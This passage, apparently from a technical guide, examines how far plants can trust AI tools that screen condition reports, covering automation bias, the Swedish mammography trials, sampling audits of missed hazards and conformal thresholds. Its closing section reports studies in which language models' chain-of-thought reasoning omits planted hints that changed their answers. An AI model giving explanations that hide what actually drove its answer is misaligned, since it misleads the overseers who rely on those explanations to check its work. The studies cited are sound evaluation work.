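If the tool misses 2% of hazards and people miss 15% whether or not the tool catches them, the errors are independent, and the share of hazards that both miss is 2% × 15%, or 0.3%. If people instead miss half of the hazards that the tool misses, that share is 1%.

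| Arrangement at the example plant | Combined miss rate | Missed hazards a year |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 15% | 60 |
| Tool alone | 2% | 8 |
| People check flagged records only | 16.7% | 67 |
| Both read everything, independent errors | 0.3% | 1.2 |
| Both read everything, people miss half of the tool's misses | 1% | 4 |
| Both read everything, people miss 90% of the tool's misses | 1.8% | 7.2 |

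To meet the illustrative limit of two misses a year, people would have to catch three-quarters of the reports the tool misses. Their overall recall of 85% doesn't show whether they can, because those reports may be harder than average for people too.

The figures for shared reading also depend on every concern being kept once a reader raises it. In practice, someone has to settle each disagreement and may side with the reader who is wrong.

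Many workplaces may not have an independent reader. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) describes a survey by Tradesafe, a safety equipment seller, in which only 23% of safety professionals said that AI-generated safety documents get an independent review. This is weak evidence about screening because the survey concerned documents that AI had helped to write, such as emergency procedures.

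### What people do with a tool's answers

The most thorough experiment on checking a tool's output comes from software engineering. In *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing*, Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues gave each of 84 students a list of suggested links between 32 software requirements and 17 tests. The researchers varied how many of the 23 true links each list contained and how many false ones it included. The students could reject suggestions and search for links missing from the list.

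Most students finished with a recall between 50% and 70%, and the recall of their starting list had no significant effect on their final recall. Students who started with low recall and low precision raised their recall by an average of 34 percentage points, while those who started high on both lowered it by seven. Twenty-six students received lists with high recall and many false links, as a cautious screening tool would produce, and their recall fell by 11 points to about 61%.

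Some movement towards the middle is inevitable, because a good list is easier to make worse and a poor one is easier to improve. The similar final results are more worrying for a plant, since they suggest that a better tool may not lead to better decisions if people can overrule it. The fourteen students who reported putting the most effort into checking the suggested links rejected many true ones, so their final recall averaged 45%, compared with 65% for those who reported less checking.

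Dekhtyar and colleagues found no significant effect from experience, confidence or the time a student took. All participants were students, so veteran engineers might still do better. But the result makes a plant's claim that "experienced staff check the output" less reassuring unless the plant has measured how well they do it. No student found every true link, but each true link appeared in at least one student's final answer. Combining the students' answers would therefore have captured every true link, though someone would still have had to deal with the false ones.

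*Using Tools to Assist Identification of Non-Requirements in Requirements Specifications* (Winkler and Vogelsang, 2018) tested whether reviewers find more errors with a tool than by hand. Students reviewed two car specifications whose items were labelled "requirement" or "information", some of them wrongly. Half the students used a tool that warned about suspicious labels.

| | Wiper control | Window lift |
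|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 20 | 17 |
| Wrong labels the tool warned about | 12 | 12 |
| False warnings | 12 | 58 |
| Result with the tool | Correction rate 11% higher than without it | 45% of examined errors corrected, against 61% without it |

The tool found a larger share of the errors in the window document, but its users did worse there than students working without it. Winkler and Vogelsang suggest that the false warnings may have misled the tool's users, though they didn't set out to test this. The evidence is thin, with only seven usable reviews of the window document, some of them by teams of two or three students. But it suggests that false alarms, besides taking time to read, may make people worse at recognising real errors, a possibility that the earlier case for tolerating low precision leaves out. Berry allows for this by judging a tool on the recall that remains after people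 have checked its output. He warns that a new algorithm with higher recall and more false alarms could leave final recall below what people achieve alone.

In a 2019 follow-up, Winkler, Grönberg and Vogelsang reported that students working without the tool missed 62% of the errors it had not warned about, while students using it missed 90%. If the same rates applied to the example plant's eight missed hazards, people reading on their own would catch about three, and people who had seen the tool's answers would catch fewer than one. Both rates are far below the nine in ten that a plant might like to assume for its committee. The tool still raised the students' overall recall from 39% to 51%, but by itself it had found 84% of the errors in one document and 66% in the other.

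This tendency to follow a machine's answer, known as automation bias, affects qualified people too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

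Language models can have a similar effect, even on people who have learned about their weaknesses. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, and the group with error-free advice scored 85%. The experiment had no group without advice, so it doesn't show whether either group would have done better with none.

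A model that writes a fluent reason for calling a leak harmless could be more persuasive than one that gives only a label. A doctor in such an experiment gets a wrong answer in half of the cases, while the example tool wrongly clears only one record in 2,125. A reader would therefore see many correct answers and have little chance to learn from the tool's mistakes.

### The Swedish mammography trial

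Medicine has much stronger evidence on how people and a tool perform together. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women in a Swedish screening program to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram.

In the other, software scored each mammogram first. It sent those with low and intermediate scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two, and the radiologists could see its findings, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to one radiologist.

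Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, reported that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% under the standard procedure, in which two trained specialists read every image. The remaining cancers were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between one screening and the next. The two specialists therefore missed about a quarter of the diagnosed cancers, although some of those tumours may not have been visible at the time. False alarms didn't increase. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, both groups had a specificity of 98.5%, which is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared.

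The improvement in recall is larger than the reduction in cancers that appeared after screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Combining these with the recall figures gives about 1.6 interval cancers (those that appeared after screening) per 1,000 women with AI and 1.8 without. Screening with AI therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared later. That is the 12% reduction in interval cancers that the trial reported, and it wasn't statistically significant.

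Some of the other additional cancers might have been found at the next screening without harm from the delay, and a few might never have caused trouble. Most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European position paper takes as a sign of benefit. Similarly, a tool that finds many more worn seals will have better recall but may not reduce failures by much, so a plant should track both.

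The trial doesn't support letting a tool close records unread, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The software was used to select which mammograms got a second reading. At the example plant, the same arrangement would mean one reading for each of the 17,000 unflagged records and two for each of the 3,000 flagged ones, or 23,000 in total. That is 42.5% fewer than reading everything twice, close to the trial's 44% reduction. But a plant that now reads each record only once would have to do 15% more readings to get the improvement.

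Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing the tool as a substitute for people. One radiologist with AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as the standard two radiologists, and AI alone detected 0.98 times as many, both close enough to count as no worse. Adding AI as a third reader, with its results hidden from the radiologists, found more cancers than two radiologists alone. In that setup, any image the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion, even if both radiologists had cleared it.

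Mammography studies also show how far the misses of people and software overlap. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the newer version of one program gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings). If the errors had been independent, the two figures would have been similar. Some interval cancers would have been invisible to any reader, so the comparison exaggerates the overlap, but it is still a reason not to multiply two miss rates together. The older version had scored 87.1% and 45.0%, so the update improved detection only of the cancers that radiologists had already found.

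The trial would be hard to copy with engineering records. Mammograms are standard images taken to find cancer, but a condition report contains whatever a technician chose to write. A missed cancer usually leads to symptoms and a diagnosis, which researchers can trace back to an earlier image. A missed leak may disappear when someone tightens the gland during routine work, and nobody connects the repair with the closed report.

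A trial also needs many cases to detect a small difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that with 80,033 women in MASAI, the difference in detection still fell just short of statistical significance, with roughly 200 cancers found in one group and 240 in the other. A single plant with 400 hazards a year could detect a large difference between two ways of working, but detecting a small one would take several plants or several years. A plant could still use the same method, assigning incoming reports at random to screening with or without the tool and then following both groups through later repairs and failures.

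### Reading first, hidden tests and lighter workloads

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to have people record their own judgment before they see the tool's answer, so they can't copy it, and to refer any disagreement to someone else. In the 2019 experiment, unaided students caught 38% of the errors that the tool had overlooked and assisted students caught 10%, which suggests how much this remedy could help. EPRI recommends a similar precaution for quality checks, which is to keep reviewers from knowing that a report is part of a check.

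Reading first saves no reading, so a plant might limit it to reports on safety equipment, where a miss costs most.

Hidden test cases deal with a different problem, the loss of alertness when hazards are rare. Some airports add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and to measure how many of these weapons they miss. A plant could mix 170 reports of known hazards into the 17,000 reports that the tool doesn't flag, raising the share of hazards from one in 2,125 to about one in 100. If readers missed 26 of the 170, their estimated miss rate on such reports would be about 15%, give or take five percentage points.

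The measurement applies only to hazards like the ones in the test. Old reports of burst pipes would be too easy to catch, so the plant should use hazards that the tool or the committee missed in the past, rewritten so that nobody recognises them. It also has to remove each test report before anyone sends a mechanic to act on it.

Volunteers in the 2005 experiment missed 30% of targets even when targets appeared in one in 100 searches. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, had more success with short practice sessions in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right. Afterwards, the volunteers stayed more willing to report a target when targets became rare again. The practice didn't make them better at telling targets from other objects, so a plant that tried this should expect more false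 alarms as well. A screening meeting could start with twenty practice reports, half of them hazards, which would take little time.

The case for limiting workload is based more on common sense than on experiments. When a tool removes the easy reports, people are left with the hard ones, and EPRI warns that they may screen fewer per hour as a result. A manager who keeps the old quota would make them rush through the reports that need the most thought. But the students who traced software links showed that more time doesn't guarantee better answers. None of these studies gives a safe number of reports per day. A plant can find its own limit by comparing how many hidden test cases its readers miss on light and heavy days.

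## How can sampling show that few hazards were missed?

A plant can estimate how many hazards its tool missed by having experts read a random sample of the records the tool left unflagged. The sample has to be large because hazards are rare among those records. At the example plant, experts would need to read about 2,260 of the 17,000 unflagged records, and find no hazards, to show with 95% confidence that the tool's recall is at least 95%. To show with the same confidence that recall is at least 99%, they would need to read about 8,960 and again find none. Some methods extract more information from each record, but every such method relies on an assumption that the plant has to justify.

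### From a random sample to a limit on misses

The sample has to come from the unflagged records. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that reading flagged records, however many, cannot establish a useful upper limit on the number of missed hazards. Reviewers who read the 3,000 flagged records would see the same thing whether the other 17,000 contained eight hazards or were all hazards.

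Before anyone reads a record, the plant fixes the tool's version, prompt and threshold, the sample size, and the result that will count as a pass. Someone then draws a sample of the unflagged records, giving each the same chance of selection. Experts judge each record against the plant's written definition of a hazard without knowing whether the tool flagged it. The easiest way to hide this from them is to mix the sampled records with flagged ones. A second expert checks each apparent hazard, and the plant counts the confirmed ones.

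The share of hazards in the sample estimates the elusion rate, which is the share in the whole pile, here 8 out of 17,000, or 0.047%. The measure comes from legal work, where firms use software to find the documents they must hand over in a lawsuit. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes it as precision among the documents that nobody reviewed.

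A low elusion rate can hide a poor tool. If the rate at the example plant were 0.5%, the unflagged pile would hold 85 hazards and recall would be 392 out of 477, or 82%. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, make this point about software that helps medical researchers find relevant studies: recall depends on the size of the unread pile as well as the share of it that is relevant. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which concerns errors in language models' answers, gives an identity that fits screening too:

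elusion rate = prevalence × miss rate ÷ share of records unflagged

For the example tool, 2% × 2% ÷ 85% is 0.047%. Once the prevalence and the number of flagged records are known, either rate determines the other, so a supplier who quotes both has given only one piece of evidence.

Statisticians often use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit from a sample. If *n* randomly chosen records contain no hazards, the elusion rate is at most about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. If the rate were 3 ÷ *n*, a sample of *n* records would contain three hazards on average, and only about 5% of such samples would contain none. A sample of 2,260 records with no hazards therefore gives an upper limit of about 0.133%, or about 23 hazards in the pile.

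The rule of three treats the pile as endless. Here the experts read more than an eighth of it, so an exact calculation gives a slightly lower limit. Suppose people have reviewed all 3,000 flagged records and confirmed 392 hazards. For recall to be at least 95%, the total number of hazards can be no more than 392 ÷ 0.95, or 412.6, which allows 20 misses. The audit must rule out 21 or more. If there were 21, a random sample of *n* records would avoid all of them with a probability of about (1 − *n* ÷ 17,000)²¹. Setting that to 5% gives

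*n* = 17,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/21)) = 17,000 × 0.133 = 2,260.

For 99% recall, the plant can allow only three misses and must rule out four, so the exponent becomes 1/4 and the sample grows to 8,960. The formula comes from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test for a recall target starts from the same figure of 21.

| Unflagged records read, with no hazard found | Most misses the result allows | Recall is at least |
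|---|---|---|
| 850 (5%) | 58 | 87% |
| 1,700 (10%) | 28 | 93% |
| 2,260 (13%) | 20 | 95% |
| 8,960 (53%) | 3 | 99% |
| 10,740 (63%) | 2 | 99.5% |

Confidence of 95% means that a tool with too many misses would pass no more than one audit in 20. It doesn't mean that a tool that passes has a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how many of the tools that plants test are bad.

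EPRI recommends that plants keep manually screening 5% to 10% of automated records in the long term, both to limit how far a tool can deteriorate unnoticed and to supply fresh human decisions for retraining. But a plant can't use one year's 5% sample to claim a recall of 95%, even if the sample finds no missed hazards. At the example plant, that result would be consistent with 58 missed hazards, seven times the real number.

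The illustrative risk target allowed two misses a year, and showing that the tool meets it would take a sample of 10,740 records. At $112 a report, the screening cost at one plant in EPRI's survey, reading that sample would cost $1.2 million, compared with $1.9 million for the whole pile. Checking recall for severe hazards alone would take an even larger sample. If the tool flags 20 severe hazards, 95% recall allows one miss, and ruling out two would mean reading about 13,200 records and finding no severe hazards among them.

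### Why a good tool often fails

The example tool has a true recall of 98%, but it would pass the 95% test only if the sample of 2,260 contains none of its eight misses, which has a probability of 0.867⁸, or 32%. The most likely result is that the experts find exactly one miss. The plant can then rule out only 34 or more misses, so the recall it can claim falls to 92%. This result doesn't show that the tool's recall is below 95%, because the sample is too small to distinguish eight misses from 21.

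A plant can make the test fairer by having experts read more records and letting the tool pass even if they find a few hazards. If they read about 6,540 records and the limit is four hazards, a tool with 21 misses still passes only 5% of the time, but the example tool passes about 85% of the time. The plant has to set the limit before the reading starts, because the 5% no longer holds if it decides to allow a hazard after finding one.

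Choosing records cleverly can't reduce the work by much unless the plant assumes something about where the hazards are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum average number of records for any audit that wrongly passes a bad tool at most 5% of the time and almost always passes a perfect one. At the example plant, such an audit must read an average of at least 0.95 × 17,000 ÷ 21, or about 770, unflagged records, even if the auditor uses the records already read to choose the next one. The plain random sample needs about three times as many.

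### Getting more from each record

If the tool gives scores, most of its misses may lie just below the threshold, so the experts could read a larger share of the records there. Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged records score close to the threshold and contain six of the eight misses. The experts read 1,000 of those 2,000 and 1,260 of the other 15,000, for the same total of 2,260. They can expect to find about three hazards instead of one.

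The plant has to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. A hazard found near the threshold stands for two, because the experts read half of that group. One found further down stands for about 12, because they read only 1,260 of those 15,000 records. If they find three near the threshold and none further down, the estimate is six misses. Without the weights, it would be 3 ÷ 2,260 × 17,000, or about 23.

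With correct weights, the estimate is right on average wherever the misses are. Its typical error falls only if the scores do place most of the misses near the threshold, in this case from about seven misses to five. However, the guarantee on recall is weaker because the plant reads so few of the low-scoring records. If it splits the 5% allowance for error equally between the two groups, it can't rule out 41 misses among the low-scoring records and 14 near the threshold. It can therefore claim only that recall is at least 88%, compared with 92% for the plain sample that found one hazard. This makes weighted sampling better for deciding whether to lower the threshold than for proving that recall is high.

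A group of rejected records can contain misses even when a sample of it contains none. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a survey of research on the heat that cities give off, used a language model to reject irrelevant papers. The researchers then sampled the rejections, most heavily where the model had reported medium confidence. Of 60 medium-confidence rejections, nine seemed promising enough to check further, but none was relevant. By the rule of three, up to 5% of the group could still have been relevant. The researchers screened the rest of the group again and recovered 12 papers. They accepted the high-confidence rejections without screening the rest of them again.

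Planting known hazards takes far less reading. If the plant runs 59 hazard records through the tool and the tool flags all of them, the plant can be 95% confident that the tool's recall is at least 95%, because a tool with lower recall would flag all 59 less than 5% of the time. Showing recall of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 records, all flagged, and 99.5% takes 598. These numbers are much smaller because every planted record contains a hazard, while only one in 2,125 unflagged records does. A good tool can still fail this test, since one with a true recall of 98% would flag all 59 records only 30% of the time.

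The 59 hazards must be a random sample of all real hazards, including those nobody has noticed. Hazards from last year's flagged records are useless for this because the tool has already flagged them. Hazards discovered through equipment failures are better because the plant found them without the tool, but they overrepresent hazards that lead to failures.

A plant can also rewrite known hazards to test a particular weakness, for example by changing "leaking" to "weeping" or cutting a description to three words. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to put an upper limit on the share of reworded hazards that the tool misses. The limit applies only to the kind of rewording the plant chose in advance, so the tool may still miss a leak described as "damp" even if it recognizes "weeping".

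### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. Reviewers of medical research have used the same method to estimate how many articles they missed. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a later version of the method to decide when to stop reading.

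At the example plant, the second catch might be a search by engineers using equipment numbers and maintenance codes. Suppose it finds 300 hazards, of which the tool had flagged 294. The tool alone found 98, the engineers alone found six, and the number that both missed is estimated by

found only by the tool × found only by the engineers ÷ found by both = 98 × 6 ÷ 294 = 2.

Adding the engineers' six gives eight misses for the tool, which happens to be correct. The plant had to read only the records that the second search returned.

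The estimate assumes that the engineers are as likely to find a hazard the tool missed as any other. If both searches tend to miss hazards in the same terse reports, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If the engineers had found only two of the tool's eight misses, the formula would have given 98 × 2 ÷ 294, or 0.7, hazards missed by both, and the plant would have estimated that the tool missed fewer than three hazards instead of eight. Earlier studies of people and software found that such shared blind spots are common, so a low estimate from two searches is less trustworthy than a high one.

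Running the same language model twice is a poor way to get a second search, and a model from another developer gives a more independent opinion. In *From Prompt to Variable* (2026), a study of facts that language models extracted from company reports, Claude Opus 5.5 judged sampled records without knowing which group they came from. Its verdicts matched across two runs 95% of the time in one audit and 97% in another. GPT-6.2 Sol, from a different developer, agreed with Claude on only 86% of 700 records. The agreement between Claude's two runs mostly measured how consistent the model is, not how often it is right.

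### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

The audits described so far test an existing threshold. Conformal risk control instead uses a set of labelled hazards to find a threshold that meets the miss rate the plant says it will accept. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proved the method's guarantee for a wide class of errors, of which missed hazards are a simple case.

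The plant scores *n* known hazards and lowers the threshold until

(hazards missed + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ accepted miss rate.

Adding one to the numerator counts the next, unseen hazard as a miss. With 399 hazards and a limit of 2%, the threshold can miss at most seven of them, since (7 + 1) ÷ 400 is 2%. Even if the threshold misses none, the plant needs at least 19 hazards to claim a 5% limit, 99 for 1% and 199 for 0.5%.

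These numbers are about a third of those needed for planted hazards because the guarantee is weaker. The miss rate is guaranteed to be within the limit only on average over all the sets of hazards the plant could have collected, not for the threshold the plant actually gets. With 19 hazards and a 5% limit, the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. More than a third of plants that followed this procedure would have a miss rate above 5%, and about one in seven would have a rate above 10%.

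The paper's tests show the same spread on a smaller scale. They used 1,000 labelled images to set thresholds for a program that outlines growths in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of each growth missed. Across 1,000 random divisions of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, which means many of the individual thresholds must have exceeded the limit. A plant that has to defend one particular threshold to an inspector can set it this way but should then test it with hazards that weren't used to set it, or with a sampling audit.

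The guarantee also requires the labelled hazards to be exchangeable with future ones, meaning that changing the order of the combined set would not change the probability of any result. Hazards found only by reading flagged records don't meet this condition, just as they don't work as planted tests. The condition also fails if next year's reports describe different equipment.

The standard method also requires that making the tool more cautious never increases its misses. Lowering a score threshold always meets this condition, but rewriting a language model's prompt may not. A prompt that asks for "any possible danger to people" could flag more records overall and still miss a slow coolant leak that the old prompt caught. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the standard method "can fail arbitrarily badly" in such cases. He proves a guarantee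 for them that holds if the procedure for choosing settings is stable, meaning that it stays close to a reference procedure that controls the risk on the full data.

*CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries written by language models, faces a similar difficulty. It uses the standard method to control invented statements. Omissions, which are closer to missed hazards, depend on two settings, so the researchers instead test combinations of settings in an order fixed in advance. A plant could do this with thresholds, starting with the most cautious, moving to less cautious ones until a test fails, and keeping the last that passed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the chance of accepting a bad threshold stays at 5% however many the plant tries, provided it fixed the order and the target beforehand.

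### Repeated checks and the decision to stop

A plant that fails an audit will want to fix the tool and try again. Legal teams often work this way. They sample the unread documents, stop if the sample is clean, and otherwise use it as training data and continue. Lewis and colleagues show that the final clean sample is weaker evidence than it seems, because repeating the test until a sample is clean makes it more likely that the result was luck.

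A tool that misses 21 hazards has a 5% chance of passing the 2,260-record test. If each audit uses a fresh sample and the fixes after each failure don't improve the tool, the chance that the tool passes at least once is 23% over five audits and 40% over ten. The plant can prevent this by planning for repeat audits. If it allows five audits with a 1% chance of error in each, the total chance of error stays within 5%, but each clean sample must contain about 3,350 records.

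The plant also can't test a revised tool on the sample that prompted the revision. If the experts find a missed report about a "weeping" seal and the developer adds that word to the tool, it will flag that report whether or not it has improved on other reports. The old sample is still useful for development, but the next test needs records that the developer hasn't seen.

The same problem arises when people read records in order of the tool's score and must decide when to stop. Lewis and colleagues give an example in which every document is relevant and the goal is to find half of them. If a team picks ten documents at random beforehand and stops reading once it has come across five of them, it will have found only 45% of the relevant documents on average.

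Their solution is to set a slightly higher target in advance. To be 95% confident of 80% recall, the team must find all 14 of 14 randomly chosen relevant documents, or 28 of 30, or 380 of 457. For 95% recall, the smallest set is 59 documents, and the team must find them all. At the example plant, the team would have to read about 2,950 of the 20,000 records at random to find 59 hazards, so this method saves no work over auditing the unflagged records. A minimal set is also vulnerable to labeling errors. If an expert wrongly labels one harmless record as a hazard and the tool ranks it near the bottom, the team will read almost the whole collection to reach it. In one of the researchers' test categories, the worst-case review effort with 14 documents was 14 times that with 30.

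Many teams rely on cruder rules, such as stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested several rules on 21 collections of research papers, with 100 runs on each and a target of 95% recall. The 50-in-a-row rule missed the target in 39% of runs. Their own rule, which samples the unread papers at random and applies the exact calculation for a finite pile, missed it in 3.3%. This rule checks the result repeatedly as the sample grows, and they acknowledge they didn't formally correct for this. Their results suggest the effect was small in these collections, but a plant that needs a strict guarantee should fix the sample size in advance.

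It is no better to estimate the total number of hazards from an early sample and stop when reviewers have found that many. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculate that in a collection of 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant, a team aiming for 95% recall would stop too early 48% of the time if it relied on an initial sample of 1,000. In another 29% of cases, the estimate would be so high that the team would never stop.

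Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, argue that a sound stopping rule needs a stated target recall, confidence level and set of assumptions. It also shouldn't depend on a setting, such as the 50 in a row, that nobody can choose well without already knowing the answer. But *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 published reviews that had excluded studies automatically and found that 57 gave no stopping rule.

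### What the auditors miss

The sample sizes above assume that the experts recognise every hazard they read. If they catch only 85%, they will overlook some of the missed hazards in the sample, so finding none is weaker evidence that the screening missed few. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari correct for this by dividing the upper limit on the elusion rate by the lowest share of hazards that the experts could be catching. The plant can achieve the same effect by enlarging the sample.

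| Share of the tool's misses that experts recognise | Clean sample needed to show 95% recall |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2,260 |
| 85% | 2,660 |
| 50% | 4,520 |
| 10% | Impossible with one reading |

The last row uses the catch rate of the students who, after seeing a tool's output, caught only a tenth of the errors it had missed. If the plant's experts did no better and the 17,000 records contained 21 hazards, the experts would have an 11% chance of finding none of them, even after reading every record. Avoiding this risk is as important a reason as fairness for having the experts read without seeing the tool's output. The plant can estimate the share of hazards its experts catch by hiding test cases among the records, as it would for ordinary reviewers.

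Experts also mistake harmless records for hazards. If they do this with 1% of harmless records, a sample of 2,260 will produce about 23 false finds, which would far outnumber the single real one. A second, more careful reading of everything they mark takes little work and removes most of these. The plant shouldn't let the second reader dismiss a find just because the tool classified the record as harmless.

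The count of 392 flagged hazards also depends on human reviewers, who usually reject a few genuine ones. If they confirmed only 384, recall of 95% would still allow 20 misses, so the required sample would stay the same. When nobody has reviewed all the flagged records, the plant has to sample both flagged and unflagged records, which makes the recall estimate less precise. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through a case with 100,000 sentences, of which a tool flags 30,000. Finding no hazards in 300 unflagged sentences and 100 hazards in 500 flagged ones supports a recall of only 85%.

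It is a more serious problem if people judge the flagged and unflagged records by different standards. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) reexamines a legal case study in which a generative AI tool reached 87.7% recall and an older system 64.4%. Junior lawyers had filtered the older system's results but not the AI tool's, and a senior expert whose idea of relevance differed from theirs had graded both. When both systems were treated the same way, the difference essentially disappeared. At a plant, auditors who count every worn seal as a hazard will find many "misses" if the screening committee counts only worn seals on safety equipment. The same people should judge a mixture of flagged and unflagged records, using one definition of a hazard.

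### When an audit expires

Applying an audit's result to next year's reports means assuming that the tool, the reports and the definition of a hazard stay the same.

EPRI describes several ways that reports, and the standards for judging them, can change. A new procedure may class as adverse a condition that was previously acceptable, so some reports that were correctly closed immediately become misses. A refuelling outage may bring many reports about systems that workers can't reach while the reactor is running. A new phone app may lead technicians to write shorter descriptions. The worst case may be a clerical change, in which a revised form puts the summary in a new field and nobody configures the tool to read it.

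Software can watch for some of this by comparing the wording and mix of new reports with those used for training. EPRI recommends such monitoring, along with a check that sends any report unlike the training data to a person. An alarm from either is a good reason for a new audit. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, because these checks use only the incoming reports and don't measure what the tool misses. For example, they wouldn't detect a change in procedure that left the text of the reports unchanged.

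Routine sampling detects a large deterioration much sooner than a small one. If the example tool's misses jumped from eight to 80 a year, a continuous 5% sample would find about four a year, the first after three months on average. If they rose from eight to 16, the sample would find fewer than one a year. Three years of 5% samples with no misses would total 2,550 records and support a recall of about 95%, but only if nothing important had changed in that time, which is true of few plants.

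A new model, prompt or threshold needs a new test even when its maker reports higher accuracy, because it may miss different hazards. EPRI advises sampling more heavily after a plant switches models, or running the old and new models side by side and gradually giving the new one more of the reports. The plant can save work at the start by testing the new version on last year's records, since people have already judged everything the old version flagged and a random sample of what it didn't. Those judgments can't provide a fair test if anyone used them to train the new version or to choose it over another. They also cover only last year's reports, so the experts still have to draw a new sample from the reports arriving now.

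## Can a model's explanation or confidence score be trusted?

A tool's explanation can help a reviewer check a record, but it is weak evidence of how the tool reached its answer. A confidence score shows the chance of an error only if the plant has checked earlier scores against what experts found. A gatekeeper may close records at scores very near 100%, where a plant rarely has enough examples to make that check.

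### Plausible, correct and faithful reasons

Suppose a contractor files this report: "Gland weeping on standby cooling pump suction valve, about five drops a minute. Drip tray fitted." The tool doesn't flag it, and its explanation is that the valve is on an out-of-service drain line. That would be a plausible reason to ignore a small leak, but the report places the valve on a standby cooling pump. Anyone who compares the explanation with the report can see the mistake.

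Suppose the tool's explanation is instead that the leak is only five drops a minute and a tray is catching it. Both facts are in the report, and an engineer might accept them as grounds for closing it, but they may not have affected the tool's answer. If the tool was trained on past decisions, and the plant closed nearly every report from this contractor, the tool may have cleared this one because of the contractor's name alone. It would then clear a report of a five-litre-a-minute leak from the same contractor and flag a report of a five-drop leak from another.

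Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. The faithful explanation here would be that the plant usually closes this contractor's reports. That is a bad reason to close a report, and the plant would want to know that the model had used it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard, requiring a faithful explanation to identify every factor that mattered to the answer and correctly describe how those factors combined. The explanation doesn't have to list every internal calculation.

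An unfaithful explanation may do no harm when staff are judging a single report, if its facts are right and justify the decision. It can mislead them when they use explanations to predict how the tool will handle other reports. An engineer who has read a hundred sensible remarks about drip rates will expect the tool to flag a large leak, but it might not.

### Planted hints

Language models can write out their reasoning step by step before answering, which is called chain of thought. To test whether that reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer, then keep the cases in which the answer changes to match the hint. The hint evidently influenced those answers, so faithful reasoning should mention it.

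Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023. In one test they rearranged the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter on new questions. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the pattern never appeared in the explanations. When the letter was wrong, the models still produced detailed arguments for it.

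In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the exercise with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions, including an expert's supposed opinion and an answer key left in the question's data. When a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning of Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a plant shouldn't assume that a thorough explanation gives the model's real reasons.

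*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was not strongly related to model size. It also varied with the kind of hint. The table omits one kind, which only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer. The last column gives examples of where something similar might occur in a plant.

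| Planted hint | Reasoning acknowledged it | Possible counterpart in a condition report |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | "Screened as harmless last time" |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | "Supervisor has no concerns" |
| Data tags contain the answer | 69.9% | A category field that somebody has already filled in |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | None likely |
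| Somebody obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% | None likely |

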